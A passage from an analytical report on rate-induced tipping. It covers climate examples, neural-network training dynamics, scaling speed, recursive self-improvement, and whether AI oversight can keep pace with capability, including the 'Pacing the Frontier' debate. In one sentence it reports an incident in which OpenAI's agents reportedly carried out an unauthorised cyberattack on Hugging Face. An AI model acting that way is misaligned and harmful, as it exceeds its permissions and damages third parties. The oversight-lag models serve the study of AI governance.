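The most direct warning of rate-induced tipping is the system's lag behind its moving base state. In Ritchie and Sieber's example, the lag exceeds three standard deviations of the system's usual fluctuations at about t = −0.6, before variance and autocorrelation rise and about two time units before escapes peak. The lag is visible in a single record, but measuring it requires knowing where the base state is, which for an ocean or an ecosystem takes a model. Sometimes there is a substitute, such as the planet's energy imbalance, which in van Westen and colleagues' simulations grew only in the runs where the circulation collapsed.

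A lag alone doesn't show how close a system is to tipping. To judge how much further the system can lag before it tips, an observer needs to know both the usual lag and the distance at which the pull towards the base state stops growing.

Before the forcing has done much, the ratio

(drift speed × relaxation time)/(distance to the hilltop)

gives a rough idea of the danger. Its critical value under steady drift is 0.25 in the small equation. It is about 0.19 in the double valley from the section on noise, if that landscape moves sideways, and 0.385 in the spiral system without rotation. A ratio of 0.01 is therefore reassuring and a ratio of 0.2 is not. A short ramp may safely go above these values, because it ends before the system has fallen far enough behind.

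Even when autocorrelation shows no trend, its level gives the relaxation time. If yearly measurements from a quiet period have an autocorrelation of 0.8, the relaxation time is −1/ln 0.8, or about 4.5 years. This works only if the measured quantity is the one that limits the response. In the peat model, someone who measured soil temperature instead of the much slower carbon would underestimate the ratio almost a hundredfold. The distance to the hilltop is harder to find, because a record from one valley contains little information about the next.

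For noise-induced tipping, a probability per year is more useful than an alarm. If the mean wait is T years, the chance of escape within H years is 1 − exp(−H/T). A mean wait of 10,000 years gives a chance of about 0.01% in any one year and 1% in a century. This chance does not depend on how long the system has already gone without tipping, so a long record without tipping is reassuring only insofar as it raises the estimate of T.

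Such a figure needs a wide range around it. In the double valley, a 10% error in the noise strength changed the predicted wait by a factor of about nine, so an estimate of 1% per century could mean anything between 0.1% and 9%. The estimate is still informative if a change in conditions shifts it by more than that. In the small equation, for example, a steady drift at half the critical rate made the wait 700 times shorter.

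Rodal and colleagues point out that if the model is known, researchers can estimate this likelihood directly from many simulated runs. Testing the estimate requires observations of many similar systems, such as a few hundred lakes under comparable conditions, because one collapse, or one century without a collapse, is compatible with almost any small probability.

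## Ramps and noise inside an AI training run

Training changes a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. At each step, a program measures the network's error on some examples, sums it up in a number called the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single weight w, the basic rule (gradient descent) is

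w_new = w − η × (slope of the loss at w).

This is the ball in the landscape again, except that it moves in steps. The learning rate η sets their size.

### State, forcing and noise

*Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) models training as a discrete-time system whose state contains the weights and anything else the training program carries from one step to the next, such as a running average of recent slopes (momentum). The stepped form of tracking that Nathaniel and colleagues use therefore applies directly. In that form, the new lag is what remains of the old lag after one step, plus the distance the base state has moved.

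The forcing is anything the developers change during training. They can change the data mix, which is the share of each kind of example, such as computer code or conversation. They can also change the reward, which is the score a network learns to increase in reinforcement learning, or a penalty weight, which sets how strongly the loss discourages something, such as large weights. The learning rate usually follows a schedule too.

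Freezing the system means continuing to train with all of these settings held constant. The base state is where the weights then settle. If the loss has curvature a around that point, each step at learning rate η removes a fraction ηa of a small disturbance, so the relaxation time is 1/(ηa) steps. With η = 0.1, that is 100 steps in a direction with curvature 0.1 and 100,000 steps in a direction with curvature 0.0001. A network has both fast and slow variables, as the peat soil does, so a ramp that is slow for some weights can be fast for others.

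Changes to the data mix, the reward or the penalty weight reshape the landscape, so they can move the base state. Changes to the learning rate can't move it, because a step of any size leaves a weight in place where the slope is zero. Itin (2026) likewise notes in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* that the minimum stays a fixed point at every learning rate. The learning rate affects only how fast the network recovers, whether the base state is stable and how strong the noise is. A settled network therefore stays at its base state when the learning rate moves at any speed between two values at which that state is stable, at least while noise is weak.

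*Training instability in deep learning* points out that in reinforcement learning, the training data come partly from the network's own behaviour. The data are therefore partly inside the system, which makes its boundary as hard to draw as it was for fresh water in the Atlantic box model.

The noise comes from batches, the random samples of examples used at each step to save time. The slope measured on a batch differs a little from the slope on the full data set.

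### Too high is not too fast

Near a valley floor, one step multiplies the distance to the floor by 1 − ηa. If ηa is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots but still gets closer. Above 2, every step takes it further away. Momentum raises this limit on ηa to 38 at the common setting of 0.9. The frozen system loses its stability at the limit, so crossing it is a bifurcation. Training that fails at a constant learning rate above the limit is therefore not rate-induced tipping, despite the word "rate" in "learning rate".

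Several studies examine how the level of the learning rate affects training, rather than how fast it changes. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, treat the weights of a tiny network as a dynamical system and find regular or irregular behaviour depending on the learning rate, which they keep constant in every run. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, study networks that must learn to wait before they respond. Above a critical learning rate, which is lower for longer waits, an update can throw the network into a region where the slopes vanish and learning stops. The damage lasts, but it occurs without a learning-rate schedule.

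In Itin's experiments with ResNet-32, an image classifier, all five runs at half the initial limit succeeded. At twice the limit, four collapsed to nearly constant predictions and one diverged. The learning rate was constant in these runs too. *Self-organized stochastic tipping in slow-fast dynamical systems* (2012) uses the term rate-induced tipping for a model neuron that stops working properly when it adapts its threshold too quickly. But the adaptation rate is constant in each simulation, so in this report's terms it is a level.

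Itin also changed the learning rate at controlled speeds, in a small network trained on 2,000 images of clothing. R is the learning rate divided by its current stability limit, so stability ends at R = 1. Two copies of the network started a millionth apart, along the direction of greatest curvature, and took identical steps while R rose by 0.003 per step. Their separation shrank, then grew back to its original size at R = 1.115 when the ramp began at R = 0.1, and at R = 1.020 when it began at R = 0.9. The longer the network spent below the limit, the smaller the separation became and the longer it took to grow back.

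Slowing the ramp does not remove this delay. In the theory, a ramp that starts at 0.1 always loses stability near 1.118 if it is slow enough and free of noise. Noise shortens the delay. With random errors of 10⁻⁷ in each slope, the network left at about 1.05 or 1.06 whether the ramp had started at 0.1 or at 0.5. With errors of 10⁻⁵, it left as soon as it crossed the limit.

The speed and starting point of this schedule determine when instability appears, but not whether it does, because the base state is unstable above R = 1 at any speed. This is bifurcation-induced tipping with a delay.

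One stability condition does depend on how quickly a schedule changes. It applies to networks whose output stays the same if someone multiplies all the weights by a constant, and to training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For a decay strength k, the schedule formula in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) can be rearranged to

B = η_next / [η(1 − kη)(1 − kη_next)].

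If B is above 1, training becomes unstable, and if B is below 1, the effective step size collapses. A constant learning rate gives a B just above 1. Keeping B at exactly 1 with k = 0.0005 requires halving a learning rate of 0.1 over about 10,000 steps.

In the paper's main test, each run held B constant, and accuracy on a standard set of images changed sharply with B. But B also determines where the learning rate ends up. The rate falls towards zero if B is below 1, and would climb towards 9.9 with B = 1.01 and k = 0.0005. The runs therefore differ in both how fast the learning rate changes and its final level, so the test cannot separate their effects.

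### The inference network that lags

The closest thing to evidence for rate-induced tipping in training comes from variational autoencoders. In these models, an inference network turns each example into a short code, and a generator reconstructs the example from the code. The loss includes a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the codes carry more information. In posterior collapse, the generator learns to ignore the code, and the code ends up carrying no information.

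In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) attributed posterior collapse to the inference network lagging behind the generator. The ideal code for an example depends on the generator, which changes during training, so the inference network has to keep adjusting. On artificial data it fell far behind, and both networks then drifted into the collapsed state. When the researchers updated the inference network until it had nearly caught up before each step of the generator, the collapse did not occur.

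Their fix also shows that two states exist under the same conditions. The extra updates usually stopped within five passes through the data. Ordinary training then continued with the full penalty, and the code remained in use. By contrast, networks given ordinary training from the start collapsed in all five runs on each of two text data sets.

But the moving target in this explanation is part of the system, since the generator is being trained too. An appendix contains a cleaner test of outside forcing. Developers often raise the weight of the KL term gradually, which they call annealing. He and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 over four different lengths of time and measured how much information about the example the code held at the end:

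| Steps from weight 0 to 1 | Yahoo (text) | Yelp (text) | Omniglot (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.19 |
| 50,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.58 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.97 |
| 120,000 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.00 |

The rows differ only in ramp speed, with the same start and end penalty weights. On the text data, the fastest ramp ended in or very near collapse, and the slowest did not. This difference lasted until training stopped, although the penalty weight was 1 in every run by then.

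This falls short of a demonstration for three reasons. The table doesn't show the spread between random seeds. The runs stopped after the learning rate had halved five times, and a small learning rate preserves differences that longer training might remove. Finally, the network was untrained when the ramp began, so it had never settled in a base state. Like Yoshioka's population, it may have been overtaken by a rising threshold before it had grown enough, and a long wait at weight 0 followed by a sudden jump to 1 might work as well as a slow ramp.

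The results also change gradually with speed instead of switching at a critical rate. On Yahoo, the number of code dimensions in use, out of 32, was 0, 4, 12 and 18. Each dimension might have its own critical rate, which would make the total look smooth, but these numbers are not enough to tell.

A simpler version of the model behaves differently. In *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) solved an autoencoder whose two networks are linear, in the limit of very large inputs. Collapse is unavoidable above a critical penalty weight, which equals the sum of the signal strength and the noise strength in the data (2 in their main example). They also proved that raising the weight smoothly to 1 leads to the same final state as starting at 1. A ramp that is too slow only delays convergence. This makes sense because they found no stable collapsed state below the critical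 weight.

### Warming up and cooling down

Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from a very low value to its working level. Developers use it because a learning rate that ruins a new network often works well later in training. A network with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. It must learn to make their product equal 1, with the loss ½(uv − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum with curvature u² + v², so pairs in which u and v are close in size are flatter and tolerate higher learning rates.

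The weights start near u = 3 and v = 1/3, with their product off by 0.01. The curvature there is 9.1, so this minimum is stable up to a learning rate η of 0.22. If η jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the error grows with nearly every step and the weights diverge. If η goes from 0.1 to 0.3 first, the error also grows, but the swings carry the weights to a flatter minimum with a curvature of about 3.2. That minimum is stable up to 0.63, so η can then rise to 0.5 without the weights diverging.

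Whether this is rate-induced tipping depends on the definition. The original minimum becomes unstable at 0.22 in both cases, so a bifurcation occurs. It could still count under the broader definition of Wieczorek and colleagues, because slow and fast passage lead to different outcomes. A proper test would use warm-ups of several lengths, all ending at the same learning rate, and then continue training at that rate. The usual comparison, with and without warm-up, tests only two speeds and, like the autoencoder runs, starts from a network that has not settled.

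The learning rate η falls toward the end of a run. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes it as both a temperature, because it scales the random jitter of the weights, and a clock, because it sets how far they move per step. If η falls slowly, the jitter shrinks in proportion to √η and the network stays close to equilibrium. If it falls too fast, the weights stop moving before they have settled. The best schedule is between these two and lowers η in proportion to 1/(1 + t/t_h), where t_h is a constant.

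Decaying the learning rate quickly can leave a permanent difference without any tipping. Suppose the loss has curvature 0.1 in some direction, and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially. If the learning rate falls to 37% of its value every 100 steps, more than a third of any initial distance from the valley floor remains however long training continues. If each such fall takes 1,000 steps, only about 0.005% remains. The network with the faster decay has stopped partway down the same basin, and it would start moving toward the valley floor again if someone raised the learning rate.

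A similar ambiguity affects *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which studied transformers that could either memorise their training tasks or learn a general rule. The theory predicted that the transformers would eventually memorise completely when that gave a lower loss, but they levelled off early. They could come closer to the prediction with a decaying learning rate. Because the comparison was with runs that had no decay, the final learning rate differed as well as the path, and either could explain the change.

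### Changing the penalty or the data midway

Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found that a network with several hidden layers jumps abruptly from a useful state to a trivial one, which ignores its input, when the penalty on large weights becomes strong enough. (They attribute the jump to networks with one hidden layer in the abstract, but to deeper networks in the body of the paper.) Near the transition both states are stable, and a network kept in training as the penalty changes switches states at a different penalty strength than one trained from scratch.

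Irreversible tipping by speed requires two stable states, but having two is not enough. In a chain of three equal weights w that must learn to multiply its input by 1, with a penalty of strength β on each weight, the resting states other than w = 0 satisfy w(1 − w³) = β. As β rises from 0 to 0.47, the useful state falls from 1 to 0.63 and the hilltop rises from 0 to 0.63, where they merge. Before they merge, the useful state at any β is therefore above the hilltop at every other β. In one variable, that rules out tipping by speed in either direction, so only the level of β matters.

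*Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) describes a network that showed no such effects. The network reconstructs flames from laser measurements, and its loss includes a penalty with an adjustable weight. Halfway through training, two groups of ten networks switched to a nearly optimal weight, one from a weight 100 times too small and the other from a weight 100 times too large. Both groups reached the same outcome as networks trained at the nearly optimal weight throughout. A sudden switch is the fastest possible ramp, so this is a fair negative result for this system, but a ramp of intermediate speed can tip a system that neither slow changes nor jumps would tip.

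A shift in the data is a more promising candidate, because it can move the useful state sideways. Suppose a unit responds to inputs near an adjustable value θ, and the inputs in the training data cluster at m. Let weight decay pull θ gently towards zero, so that it changes at a speed of

η[(m − θ)e^(−(m − θ)²/2) − 0.01θ]

per step. The unit learns only from inputs it already responds to a little, so the pull towards m is strongest at a distance of 1 and then fades. Now let m move from 0 to 6. At 0.5η per step, the unit follows about 0.6 behind. At η per step, it is still about 4 behind when the data stop moving. The pull from the data is then weaker than the decay, and θ slides back to zero for good.

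A stable state close to m exists at every moment, so this is rate-induced tipping in the strict sense. The critical speed is proportional to the learning rate, so a lower learning rate makes the unit more vulnerable to a moving data mix. It is unclear whether this happens in a large network, because other units may take over the unit's function.

Three well-known observations involve changes in data, but their usual experiments do not vary speed:

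- Warm-started training continues from a network trained on part of the data. It can generalise worse than training on everything from the start. The two networks begin from different places, and the extra data arrive all at once.
- Critical learning periods are early stretches in which poor data, such as blurred images, do damage that later training does not repair. The damage lasts, but experimenters vary when the blur occurs and how long it continues, not how gradually it clears.
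- In fine-tuning, the data mix jumps from broad to narrow in a single step. Comparing a model's behaviour before and after, or after two different sets of data, does not test what a gradual change of mix would have done.

Each of these could be turned into a test of speed by adding intermediate ramps between the same two data mixes.

### Batch noise and escape

Kramers' formula carries over to training with a change of units. Let s² be the variance of the slope between single examples and n the number of examples in a batch. If one time unit is 1/η steps, then

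σ² = ηs²/n.

A higher learning rate or a smaller batch therefore means stronger noise. In the double valley, starting from σ = 0.2, halving the batch size cuts the mean wait before a jump to the other valley from 1.2 million time units to about 2,300. A schedule that raises the learning rate also raises the noise, so it is hard to separate the effect of the speed of change from the effect of noise in training.

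Batch noise breaks several of the formula's assumptions. Its strength depends on the current weights. With a squared-error loss, each example contributes to the slope in proportion to its own error, so if the network fits every example exactly, the noise vanishes and the network can't escape, however long it trains. The noise also acts only in directions where the examples' slopes differ. A rare batch of extreme examples can act as a single large shock.

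The size of the training steps also affects how far a weight strays from its valley floor. Itin gives the variance of the weight around the floor as ηs²/[2a(1 − R)], where s² is the variance of the slope in each step. For a tiny learning rate this is the formula used for warning signals in other systems, but at R = 0.9 the variance is ten times as large. Kramers' formula leaves out this increase, so it underestimates escapes when the learning rate is near its limit. It also assumes that the system has settled, but a training run may end before its slower directions settle.

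Changing the random seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the batches, so differences between seeds may not come from batch noise. In one of Itin's settings, a modified optimiser at twice the learning-rate limit, two of five ResNet-32 runs trained normally and three collapsed. These runs used all the images at every step, so there was no batch noise, and the starting weights probably caused the difference.

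The autoencoder runs did include batch noise. On Yahoo, at a constant penalty weight of 0.8, all five seeds collapsed. At 0.4, the runs used 8.0 code dimensions on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Outcomes vary most near the border between the two states, as expected if chance decides close cases, but the runs do not show whether the decisive difference arose at the start or during training.

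Two training runs can end with very different weights and still perform the same task, so a difference in weights alone is not enough to show tipping. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, trained pairs of networks that initially differed by at most 10⁻⁸ in each weight. At some constant learning rates the difference grew exponentially, even without noise. The transition to this behaviour occurs near a learning rate of 7.5, which is also where the networks learned to classify handwritten digits fastest.

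### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with a network that has settled under one setting, such as a data mix or a penalty weight, and move it to another setting at different speeds. One group of runs would switch at once, and other groups would take 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Every run would then continue at the final setting for several times the network's slowest relaxation time, with a learning rate well above zero so that the weights can keep changing.

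Slow ramps also give a network more training steps than fast ones. To remove that difference, the fast groups should first train at the old setting until the total number of steps matches. Further runs should hold the setting constant at several values in between to check that the base state survives at each. Otherwise, a hidden bifurcation could be mistaken for an effect of speed.

Five seeds per speed are too few. If none of five runs tips, the chance of tipping could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If none of twenty runs tips, the upper limit is 14%. Half of the seeds should share their starting weights and differ only in batch order, which would show how much of the variation comes from noise.

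The final measurements should include behaviour as well as loss, because two states can have the same loss and behave differently. For a language model, that means a fixed set of tests, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or gives a false answer under pressure, at the start, in the middle and at the end of the hold. The possible results would point to different mechanisms:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
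|---|---|
| Fast and slow ramps differ at first, and the gap closes during the hold | Lag |
| Fast ramps end in a different state and stay there, while slow ramps do not | Rate-induced tipping |
| Runs switch at random times during the hold, sooner with smaller batches | Noise-induced tipping |
| Every run switches, at any speed | A critical level |

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment of this kind, though one may exist. Itin's is the closest recent one. It uses controlled ramp speeds, several seeds and added noise, but its ramps cross a stability limit and it measures the separation between two copies instead of behaviour. The annealing runs of He and colleagues are older but closer in design. To test this, they would need a settled start, a long hold at a constant learning rate and many more seeds, which would take modest compute on networks of that size.

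## Whether the speed of scaling could cause a shift

AI companies keep training larger models, and sometimes a new model has an ability or habit that the previous one lacked. Scaling more slowly would usually have made no difference, because developers normally train each size separately, from fresh random weights. With the same data and recipe, the larger model turns out the same whether it is trained a month or three years after the smaller one. Any difference between the two therefore comes from their size, not from the speed of scaling.

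Rate-induced tipping requires a state that persists while conditions change, because the system tips when that state falls behind the change. Wieczorek and colleagues mention a type of nerve cell that tolerates a very high voltage if the voltage rises slowly, and fires only if it rises fast. Comparing several such cells, each long settled at its own voltage, would never reveal this effect. Comparing separately trained models has the same limitation, because no state carries over from one model to the next.

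Some things do persist between generations of models. Developers carry over weights and data, use existing AI systems in their research, and continue their testing and oversight from one model to the next.

### Weights and data that carry over

Developers often continue training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. They also train new models to imitate an older model's answers (distillation) or train them on text that older models wrote (synthetic data). Part of the old state then carries over to the new model.

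Suppose some trait, such as how often a model refuses requests, would settle at b if the model learned only from fresh material. Each new model takes a share m of the trait from its predecessor and the rest from fresh material. If b moves by v per generation, the trait trails it by

lag = mv/(1 − m).

The lag is one generation's change when m = 0.5 and nine generations' change when m = 0.9. As in the earlier lag formula, more speed only lengthens the lag. But the speed v is the change per generation, not per year, so if b moves a fixed distance each year, releasing twice as many models halves v and therefore the lag. If models learned only from their predecessors (m = 1), errors would accumulate with each generation, however slowly new generations came.

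Tipping would also require the new data's pull on the trait to weaken as the trait falls behind, as happened with the unit that lost its moving cluster of data. Continued training at least starts from a network that may have settled, unlike most of the training experiments in the previous section. A test would move several chains of models from one data mix to another, some in a few large steps and others in many small ones. Without such a test, the only support for this route is its mechanism.

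### AI systems that help to build their successors

If AI systems do part of the research that produces the next AI systems, the persistent state is the capability of the whole research operation, including the people in it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a small extra gain ξ in that capability. It makes further progress harder, because the easy improvements are used up, and it makes research more productive, after a delay τ:

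dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ).

The speed of progress is v, σ is how quickly research gets harder, and a is how much improvements in AI speed up research. Only a fraction χ of that speedup passes testing and reaches the next system. The gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R = χa/σ is above 1, and shrinks if R is below 1.

The speed v multiplies both terms, so it cancels out of the condition. More money or computing power makes capability rise faster without moving the system across the threshold. In rate-induced tipping, by contrast, the recovery rate does not rise with the speed of the outside change, so a fast enough change can outpace recovery.

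Faster scaling makes the amplification show sooner, but its growth rate can't exceed (ln R)/τ. With R = 1.5 and a delay τ of half a year, the extra gain needs at least ten months to double, however much research a company does.

In Burtsev's scenarios, which use invented numbers, speed is a poor guide to whether a system has tipped. Feedback too weak to amplify anything still brings the higher of his two capability thresholds forward from year 96 to year 74. In another comparison, three research groups that exchange results freely take about 2.8 years to get from the lower threshold to the higher one, while competing blocs with 50% more research effort take about 4.4. Amplification also ends in these scenarios because research keeps getting harder. Every run approaches the same ceiling, so none of them counts as tipping under the definitions based on end points.

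Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar threshold from economics. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues while the number of researchers, the computing power and the other outside inputs stay fixed. This condition applies to the frozen system, so it defines a critical level of feedback. They estimate that for an acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on a standard index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the effect at roughly 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and they see signs that it is rising. The 9% figure relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, so the distance to the threshold is uncertain.

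A more literal use of tipping theory is *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a June preprint without peer review. It models an "AI singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, as

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX).

X is AI capability, and F, which rises steadily, is the push from computing power, data and investment. Low capability is stable until F passes a fold, after which X grows rapidly. If q is positive, X levels off at a second stable state. X reaches infinity in a finite time only if q is zero, which removes the saturating term.

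An earlier climate model used the same equation, with X as a change in temperature. The preprint does not calibrate X to any measure of AI, and readers can't tell from it whether real AI development has a fold. It also places rate-induced tipping outside its framework. Like the textbook fold, its equation can't tip through speed alone, because the base state and the hilltop move towards each other as F rises.

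The speed of scaling changes only when the runaway happens. In the preprint's example without saturation, F reaches the fold after about 267 time units, and the runaway follows about 44 units later, according to its formulas. If F rose eight times as fast, it would reach the fold after 33 units, and the runaway would follow 22 units later.

### Oversight that has to keep up

Testing and oversight are the most natural candidate, because they persist and people already describe them as falling behind. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures that trail quickly changing capabilities. One of its examples is that the American and British AI institutes then assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the systems companies used internally.

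The following illustration is the author's own and not a published result. Let c be capability and s the level of capability that current oversight can handle. If oversight closes a fixed share of the gap per unit of time,

ds/dt = k(c − s),

and c grows exponentially at rate g, then s settles at a constant fraction of c:

s/c = k/(k + g).

For the pace of c, a rough stand-in is the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that this had grown from about an hour and a half to 12 hours within a year, which is a doubling every four months. The earlier trend was a doubling every seven months. The values of k are assumptions:

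| Capability doubles every | s/c if oversight responds in 6 months (k = 2 per year) | s/c if it responds in 12 months (k = 1 per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 63% | 46% |
| 4 months | 49% | 32% |

When capability grows faster, oversight covers a smaller share of it, but that share holds steady over time, and the system doesn't tip at any growth rate g. The lag in time even shrinks. With k = 2, oversight is where capability was 4.7 months earlier under the old trend, and 4.1 months earlier under the new one. This happens because the equation lets the catching-up effort grow without limit as the gap widens.

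*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes a related point without a model of this kind. When capabilities change faster than the response to them, the gap between capability and control need not widen, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and a company can delay deployment. In the illustration, whether the gap widens depends on how it is measured, because the ratio s/c is constant while the difference c − s grows as fast as c does. If harm depends on the difference, steady exponential growth at any rate eventually pushes it past any fixed tolerance, and slower growth only delays this.

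A critical rate exists only if oversight's ability to catch up weakens as the gap grows. This is plausible, because testers need some understanding of a system to design tests for it, and they may learn less from each failure when the system is far ahead of them. Let D be the number of doublings by which capability leads oversight, and suppose oversight makes up 2D/(1 + D²/4) doublings a year. This rate peaks at two a year, when D = 2, and then declines. Under the seven-month trend, capability gains 1.7 doublings a year and the gap settles at 1.1. Under the four-month trend, capability gains three a year, which is more than oversight can make up, so the gap keeps growing.

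The critical rate of one doubling every six months depends on the numbers chosen for this version. Other equally reasonable numbers would make both trends slower than the critical rate, or neither. Finding out which numbers are right would require measuring how quickly evaluators catch up when they are a little behind and when they are far behind.

Even in this version the failure is not permanent. If capability stopped growing when the gap had reached five doublings, oversight would narrow the gap to one doubling in about 2.3 years. The gap is a long excursion like those in peat soils, and a lasting shift would need something like a second stable state.

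Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, supply one. Their adapting system follows an outside condition E by adjusting its preferred condition ε, through the same linear equation as the oversight illustration, and its health x depends on the mismatch:

dε/dt = α(E − ε)

dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (E − ε)².

For any constant E, the system adapts fully and x = 1 is stable. If E rises steadily at rate r, the mismatch settles at r/α. If r/α exceeds 1, the healthy state disappears and x collapses, so the critical rate is α when E rises indefinitely. If E rises by less than 1 in total, a system that starts fully adapted does not collapse, however fast the rise.

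Vasconcelos and colleagues then join many such systems in a network, where each one's ability to adapt depends on the health of its neighbours. Systems with few connections adapt slowly and collapse first. The well-connected ones follow because they have lost the neighbours that helped them adapt. In simulations of 30 networks of 1,000 systems each, every system collapsed above a critical rate of change, and just below it only some networks survived. They concede that in some real networks, more connections could instead spread shocks faster.

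The paper includes AI regulation among its examples, in one paragraph without data, and says that AI development outpaces regulatory institutions by "many orders of magnitude". If that were literally true, regulation in the model would already be far beyond its critical rate, unless the total change was small. Nobody has estimated α for a regulator or an AI company's safety team. The paper therefore shows what a rate-induced collapse of oversight would look like, but not whether real oversight has the threshold that makes such a collapse possible.

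Human skill might also have a second stable state. In the model of *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people who lean on AI explore less on their own and become less able to adapt to new problems, even while they finish current tasks faster. If that ability falls below a minimum level, it continues down to a low stable state, even though the high one still exists. This would matter for oversight if people used AI assistance to check AI systems.

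However, the threshold the paper derives is a level of AI use. More assistance lowers the high state and raises the minimum until they meet, so speed alone cannot cause the collapse, as in the singularity preprint. Speed might cause it in a version with more variables, such as one where institutions take years to notice the loss of skill and respond.

### What the advocates of a slower pace claim

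By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to a copy of its signatory list posted on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he worries that AI systems that help build better AI could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand and control it. His other reason was an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on the company Hugging Face.

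Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, makes a comparison with Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. The comparison is about mismatched speeds, as adaptation lag is.

The September essay's argument is about a shortage of time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's hope for "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", which researchers could use to make the models safer. In that sentence, the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability, and the pace determines how well prepared people are when models reach it. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, but his argument doesn't depend on oversight failing above a particular rate.

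A race against a deadline also has a boundary speed. If the safety work needs three years and the dangerous level is two years away, progress has to slow to two thirds of its current pace. But only the total time matters in such a race, so a one-year pause followed by a return to full speed works as well as a steady slowdown that adds a year. With a critical rate, returning to full speed after the pause could still tip oversight, so the peak speed would need a limit.

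One proposal from late 2026 concerns speed itself. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "A Speed Limit to Prevent Full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) among Amodei's principles for legislation. Whether a speed limit can prevent this depends on what it restricts. In Burtsev's minimal model, a cap on research effort would delay the amplification but not prevent it, while a cap on the share of research done by AI systems would weaken the feedback.

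The essay with those principles, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Lifland's reply for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about how much time safety work needs and who would use a delay to get ahead. Neither claims that reaching the same capabilities too quickly would push oversight into a state from which it could not recover, so neither argument involves a critical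 rate.
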